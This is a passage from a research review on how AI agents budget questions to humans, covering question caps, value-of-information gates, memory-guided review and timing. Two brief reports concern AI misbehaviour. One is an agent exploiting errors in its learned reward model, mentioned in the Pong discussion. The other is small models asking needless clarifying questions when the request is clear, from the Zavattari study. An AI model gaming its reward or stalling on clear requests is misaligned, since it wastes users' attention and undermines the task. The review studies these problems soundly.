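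It also depends on whether the teacher can answer. GPT-4o solved only 73 of the 150 tasks itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the agent skip a question if the teacher had usually failed on similar tasks, unless there were too few similar tasks to judge. In a replay of 111 failures, the agent needed 45 calls to obtain 20 successful demonstrations with this rule, compared with about 57 with random selection. In live runs across both sets of tasks, the full method reduced calls by 22.6% on average, while the number of successes changed by −4 to +3. As in Torrey and Taylor's experiments, choosing when to use a limited budget made it more effective.

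Recent robot experiments provide less evidence about timing. *BEE* (2026) compares methods with equal amounts of robot data, but the rates of human intervention aren't directly comparable, so one method's advantage could come from more human help instead of better timing. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) continues the approach of letting the robot request help and uses separate rules for calling the person and for taking control back.

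### Two reasons to ask late

These experiments support asking many questions early but keeping some for later. There are two possible reasons why late questions help, and they have different consequences for a designer.

One reason to keep asking questions is that the agent reaches new states as it improves. The human's earlier answers are still correct, but they don't cover those states. Once the agent stops improving, it has little reason to continue asking.

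The other is that conditions change, so earlier answers become wrong. The agent then needs to save some questions for as long as changes remain possible, even if it has stopped improving. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that never uses feedback after acting can make errors in proportion to T, even if the user's preferences change only once. Suppose a customer wants refunds as store credit up to some random point in 10,000 requests, and in cash after that. An assistant that gets no feedback can do no better than switch to cash halfway through, and it is wrong about 2,500 times on average. If it is told about its first error after the change, it makes only that one error.

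An agent with a limited budget may have to use a question to discover that error, so Li and Li spread the questions over the whole run.

Even spacing can work well for either reason, so its success doesn't show which one applies. An experiment could separate them by giving an agent early questions about states it would normally reach only later. A simulated robot task with 700 questions, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, would be suitable. In one version, the judge's preferences would stay the same. In the other, they would change halfway through, for example from fast walking to slow walking. Both versions would compare five schedules:

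1. All questions at the start, about the untrained agent's own behaviour.
2. All questions at the start, about recordings of other agents at every stage of training.
3. A falling rate.
4. An even rate.
5. A rising rate.

If late questions help only because the agent reaches new states, asking early questions about the recordings should work about as well as spacing questions evenly when preferences stay the same. If preferences change, this approach should fail after the change, because no early answer can reveal what the judge will want later. The recordings should include both fast and slow walking, so that the change makes old answers wrong without requiring the agent to reach new states.

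If the recordings fall short even when preferences stay the same, that would suggest the problem seen in Pong, where the agent exploits errors in its own reward model. Recordings of other agents may not show the behaviour that exploits those errors, so the agent would still need to ask about its own behaviour during training.

The experiment should measure the total true reward over the run as well as the final result, because early answers can prevent errors along the way. It should use the same method for choosing questions within each set of clips, and fix all settings in advance. Ten runs for each combination would make 100 training runs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour for 5,000 answers, so even 100 of those longer runs would have cost about $6,100.

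## Language-model agents with a cap on questions

Agents built on language models often get only a handful of questions per task. In customer service, each conversation has its own small budget, and one needless question can use it up. Recent experiments bear on two disputes about these agents: whether counting questions is the right way to limit demands on a person's attention, and whether an agent can tell when a question is worth asking.

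### What a cap of one to three questions does

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airline and telecom support and online shopping. Another language model, GPT-5.5, played the customer. It opened with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked for them. A shopper might begin with "Find me milks & creams" and leave out the dietary requirements, package size and price limit.

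They measured the task's official score, out of 100, and a "user-attention cost". Each question adds 1 unit, plus up to 1 unit if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the user can't know the answer, the agent could look it up, or the task doesn't need it. Another language model scores both penalties. A question with a readability of 16 out of 20 and a value of 8 out of 10 adds 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

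The table compares each cap with unlimited asking:

| Cap | Questions asked | Cut in attention cost | Reward lost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 2.8 points | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 4.0 points | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 7.1 points | 86% | 49% |

The last two columns differ because agents earn most of their reward without asking anything. They scored 35.4 with no questions and 49.4 with unlimited questions, so asking adds 14 points. Agents capped at one question lose about half of that gain, which is a better measure of the cap's effect than the 86%.

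The effect also depends on the task. In the online store, one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can state several requirements in one reply. In the other three domains, it kept only 20% to 35%.

With a cap of three, the attention cost in the store was 10% higher than with no cap. A cap can't add questions by itself, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the prompt, which tells the agent how many questions it may ask and apparently leads some agents to ask more.

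A cap of three removes questions that had added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, roughly half the average. The cap therefore implies a price, as in the theory of paid questions, and a user is better off with it if they would give up more than about 2 points to avoid one unit of attention cost.

Telling agents to ask sparingly worked much less well than capping them at three questions. The instruction cut attention cost by 16% and reward by 2.4 points. The cap reduced reward only slightly more, but cut attention cost by more than twice as much.

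### What a count leaves out

The cap applies to messages, and one message can contain several questions. Without a cap, agents sent an average of 2.84 messages containing about 5.4 questions. With a cap of one, 64% of their messages combined several questions, up from 53%.

The cap also excludes compulsory exchanges such as identity checks. Under the caps, agents made about 3.7 of these per conversation, more than all their optional questions, so a customer may not notice being asked one fewer optional question. If each compulsory exchange also counts as a unit, the savings fall from 73% to 38% with a cap of one, from 52% to 27% with a cap of two, and from 36% to 17% with a cap of three.

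Zhang and colleagues tested how well question counts match people's impressions by asking two annotators to compare 120 pairs of transcripts. In half of the pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. For these pairs, the annotators found the questions in the conversation that had more of them more burdensome in 91% of their answers, but found that conversation as a whole more tiring in only 63%.

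In the other pairs, which had equal numbers of questions, annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the answers that chose one of the two. Ranking the conversations in each pair by the judged value of their questions alone matched 74% of these answers, so value accounted for nearly all of the result. Ranking them by the number of words in the questions matched 57%, close to chance, so people seem to mind low-value questions more than long ones.

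The annotators read the conversations but didn't have to answer the questions. Zhang and colleagues also picked pairs with a clear gap in attention cost, so the agreement could be lower for typical conversations.

The results support counting questions to enforce a limit, but not to measure the burden on the human. A designer can stop an agent after its third question without judging any of the questions. A limit on the attention questions demand would need a reliable judge to score every message during the conversation, whereas the judge in the experiments scored the questions only afterwards.

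### Estimating what an answer is worth

A cap doesn't tell an agent which questions to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose calculating the benefit of each question from the agent's own beliefs:

1. List the possible things the user might want and give each a probability.
2. Calculate the expected reward of the best action under those probabilities.
3. For each candidate question, predict the possible answers, update the probabilities for each one, and calculate the expected reward of the best action afterwards.
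4. Ask the question with the largest improvement if that improvement exceeds a fixed charge, c. Otherwise, act.

Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to a customer wanting cash and 30% to the customer wanting store credit, and the right choice is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0. Acting now earns 0.7 points on average and acting after an answer earns 1, so the question is worth 0.3. If the right choice is worth 10 points, the question is worth 3. If the company pays every refund in cash, the question is worth 0 even though the assistant's uncertainty about what the customer wants is the same, because the answer can't change what the assistant does.

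Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best of several tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. One test combined animal guessing, with 1 point for a correct answer, and diagnosis, with 10 points. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash varied with the charge per question:

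| Charge per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate beliefs that asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the charge does at least as well on average as one that never asks. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated what the answers were worth. If the assistant puts the chance of cash at 70% when it is really 95%, it values the question at 0.3 instead of 0.05 and accepts too high a charge. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis, where most of the points are, than for animals.

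Zhang and colleagues adapted the method for their customer-service agents, with worse results. Their agents ask a question only when they expect the answer to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than about 0.27. Without a cap on questions, this rule raised attention cost by 4% and lowered reward by 2 points compared with unlimited asking.

They then tested it on three GPT models under the same caps as before. The agents asked as many questions as those with a cap alone, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and reward was 4.6 points lower at equal attention cost. Among the questions the original gate had approved, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings.

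A stricter gate didn't solve this. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.65, the agents asked 1.73 and 0.44 questions per conversation, but scored 4.2 and 3.0 points lower than capped agents that asked the same number. If the estimates rank questions badly, a higher threshold removes more questions without reliably keeping the most useful ones.

The adapted gate measures uncertainty but ignores how bad a wrong decision would be, so this isn't a test of Dong and colleagues' own method. It does show that the formula is only as reliable as the model's estimates.

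### Checking questions against memory

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a simpler check. Before the agent sends an optional question, a second call to the same model compares the question with a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. That call then approves, rewrites or blocks the question.

At the same caps, this memory-guided review reduced attention use by another 13% but also lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below out of 10 but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in reward between it and a capped agent that used the same amount of attention. The benefit is therefore that the agent asks fewer pointless questions.

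Without the memory, review removed good and bad questions alike, and reward was 0.7 points lower at equal cost. In telecom support, GPT-6-Astra often asked again for a phone number the customer had already given. With no memory, 36% of its questions about the phone line were repeats. A longer excerpt of the conversation lowered this to 18%, and a permanent record lowered it to 1%.

In the online store, the reviewer made the opposite mistake and blocked useful questions. It treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences, so it blocked questions about size when the page listed the available sizes. Even agents with unlimited questions learned only 31% of the requirements that shoppers held back, and reviewed agents learned 23%. Requiring the reviewer to justify each block raised reward by 5.2 points on three models. The same change seemed to lower reward in a small trial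 on retail support, so Zhang and colleagues used it only for the store.

### Models and tasks differ in what questions achieve

Some models gain much more from their questions than others. When models could ask unlimited questions, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

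The best cap therefore depends on how efficiently a model asks. If a unit of attention is worth 3 points of reward, the three most efficient models do best with two or three questions, and the other five do best with one. Giving the weakest model the most questions because it needs the most help would reverse this allocation.

Caps were less useful in research tasks, where an agent had to identify something from clues. The simulated user held between 2 and 20 further clues and revealed one per question. Across five models, caps of one to eight questions cut attention cost by only 16% and reward by 3.1 points. Memory-guided review cut attention cost by another 5% and reward by another 0.9 points. At 3 points per unit of attention cost, neither caps nor review was better than unlimited asking. Each question brought new information that the agent couldn't get elsewhere, so there were fewer wasteful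 questions to remove.

### Equal risk, unequal benefit

Many agents ask for help when their estimated risk of failure is high. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is the wrong quantity, even if the estimate is perfect. The risk of failure describes what happens if the agent continues alone. The benefit of help is the difference between two expected results:

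Benefit = (expected result with help) − (expected result without help)

Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of mishandling each of two refunds. In the first, it doesn't know which policy applies, and asking the supervisor can lower the risk to 10%. In the second, it has already sent the money to the wrong account and nobody can get it back. Asking helps only with the first refund, but an assistant that asks whenever the risk exceeds a threshold would ask about both or neither.

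Recalibrating a score usually doesn't help it separate cases. It usually means stretching or compressing the scale so that, for example, cases with a score of 80% fail 80% of the time. The cases stay in the same order, so any group that a threshold selects on the new scale could already be selected by a threshold on the old one.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured the loss in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out through text. They replayed a task to a given point and then tried each available action from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. Regret is how much worse the chosen action did than the best of the three.

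An agent that asked for help based on its failure risk had an average regret of 0.506. Choosing the best risk thresholds in hindsight lowered this to 0.275. A controller trained on the results of all three actions had an average regret of 0.110.

A stricter comparison changed only what the score predicted, keeping the inputs, the learning method and the way of setting thresholds the same. Regret was 0.513 when the score predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the result of handing over. Among situations with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, with the two kinds mixed along the whole range. Recalibrating a separate confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged.

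They also tested the controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the agent handed off:

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The agent could also quit, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from quitting at better moments and how much from handing over at better moments. No test used a human helper, and in the other tests the gain depended on how much the help could achieve. It was smaller on a set of science tasks, and very small on two sets of reasoning questions where the "help" was the same model checking its own answer.

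The argument also applies to a threshold that changes with the budget. Raising the threshold as questions run out makes the agent ask less often, but it doesn't prioritize the refund that the supervisor can fix over the one that nobody can. If help works in 46% of high-risk cases at every level of risk, an assistant with 500 questions wastes about 270 of them wherever it sets the threshold. The rules for saving questions avoid this because they compare the benefit of asking a question, rather than the risk of an error, with the value of saving it for later. Ranking cases by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit when the helper always succeeds and all errors are equally serious.

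### When one request leads to another

Help can also fail because its effect doesn't last. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate an agent's chance of completing a household task. A threshold on this estimate worked well for deciding whether to stop or hand over the rest of a task, but badly for requesting help one step at a time. A stronger helper would briefly improve the situation, but the agent would get into difficulty after taking over, and the threshold would trigger another request.

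Their solution gives each request a price, r, and asks for help when

r < (increase in the chance of success) / (increase in the expected number of requests)

The number of requests includes the original request and any follow-ups. Suppose one request raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points but needs three follow-ups, while another raises it by 10 points and needs none. The first gives 5 points per request and the second gives 10. If r is 8 points per request, the agent makes only the second.

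Min and colleagues estimate how each situation leads to the next, calculate the best policy for a given r, and adjust r until the expected number of requests matches the budget. The agent asked for help about once per task and performed about as well as it did with help at every step, or about eight times. The method keeps to the budget only on average, and the help came from stronger models or extra search, not from people.

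### Questions that lose their value during a task

Even a useful question can come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point while the agent was working. They ran 84 task variants more than 6,000 times. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded in a benchmark of tasks that use software tools:

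| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If the goal is missing, the agent doesn't know what to produce, so everything it does may be wrong. For example, an agent might take 30 actions on a report for calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. A missing input, such as which file to use, affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by searching. An answer that arrives very late may do harm, because the agent has to reconcile it with finished work.

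The pattern isn't universal. In code-repair tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit after 90% of the work still raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68. Some groups were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

An agent with one question can't always save it for a better use. If it is unsure about the goal, the benefit of asking falls by more than two thirds between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. The rules for saving questions assume that a request the agent passes over is gone and that another will follow. Here the agent can still ask the same question later, but the answer loses value with every action it takes.

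Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask, and none asked at the best time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

### Asking despite having the answer

An agent may also ask when the request is clear. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave small language models requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and a list of three items. When only one draft was addressed to Sam, most of the models still asked which draft the user meant in more than 80% of cases.

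The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model was about to ask a question. In four of five model families, the activity correctly represented the request as clear even when the model went on to ask. Altering this representation, which they tried in two families, hardly changed whether the model asked. Altering the activity linked to asking turned between 72% and 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the family. In the fifth family, Phi-4, needless questions coincided with real uncertainty in the model's internal activity.

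For those four families, better estimates of ambiguity wouldn't help, because the decision to ask doesn't depend on them. A control outside the model can use those estimates instead. On one model, Qwen2.5-3B, Zavattari and colleagues intervened only when the classifiers indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask. Across three runs of 200 requests, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions instead increased the number of times its overseer had to step in.

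The setting was artificial, and only 5 of the 13 model families tried were suitable for the study. The overseer was a fixed rule, although human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues' larger models responded only weakly to an instruction to ask sparingly.

### Simulated users and tired people

The customers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments answered only what the agent asked. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one question, memory-guided review raised reward by 11.7 points with these customers but lowered it by 2.5 points with customers who followed the benchmark's original instructions. Caps reduced attention cost with both kinds of customer. Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind is more realistic.

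Simulated customers also never get tired, annoyed or careless. None of the language-model experiments discussed here measures whether people's answers get worse as requests multiply, so it is unknown how quickly this happens with an agent's questions. Even a modest decline would matter. Suppose the assistant would otherwise be wrong on 30% of the requests it asks about, and its supervisor's error rate starts each session at 5% and rises by 1 percentage point every 20 questions. If the assistant asks 500 questions in one session, the supervisor's error rate reaches 30% by the end, and the answers prevent about 62 errors. If it asks 50 questions a day for ten days and the supervisor recovers overnight, the answers prevent about 119.

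Both schedules use 500 questions, so a cap on the total can't distinguish between them, but a daily limit could. The assistant could also raise its threshold for asking during each session, since asking helps only if the supervisor is less likely to be wrong than the assistant. In the single long session, the threshold would rise from a 5% risk of error to 30%.

Dong and colleagues use the same charge for every question, but note that their method would also work with a charge that varies. To set a varying charge, a designer would need measurements from the people who answer the questions, including how accurate they are late in a session.

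### Whether agents adjust as the cap runs down

None of these agents has a rule for changing its threshold as it uses up its questions. Dong and colleagues' algorithm caps the number of questions but applies the same charge c to each one. The gate that Zhang and colleagues combined with a cap also keeps one threshold throughout. Min and colleagues choose a different charge per question for each budget, then hold it constant during a task. Zhang, Wan and colleagues didn't test a fixed budget of handoffs.

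Memory-guided review comes closest, because the reviewer sees how many questions are left. The reviewer's instructions call this number an upper limit but don't explain how it should affect the decision. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the reviewer becomes stricter or more lenient as the number falls.

Their other figures suggest that a cap mostly cuts off late questions instead of making agents more selective from the start. With a cap of one, requests for information made up 94% of optional questions, up from 76% without a cap, mainly because later confirmations and suggestions disappeared. With a cap of three, agents left an average of 1.1 questions unused. In some of those conversations, the agent may have had nothing left to ask, but in others it could have used a spare question if its threshold for asking had been lower near the end.

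To adjust its threshold well, an agent has to forecast how much of its budget the rest of the task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar skill with budgets for computation and actions. At each step, the agent had to predict a range for what it still needed and warn if it was unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, general ability and budget awareness had a correlation of only about 0.35. The researchers also found that training can improve this awareness.
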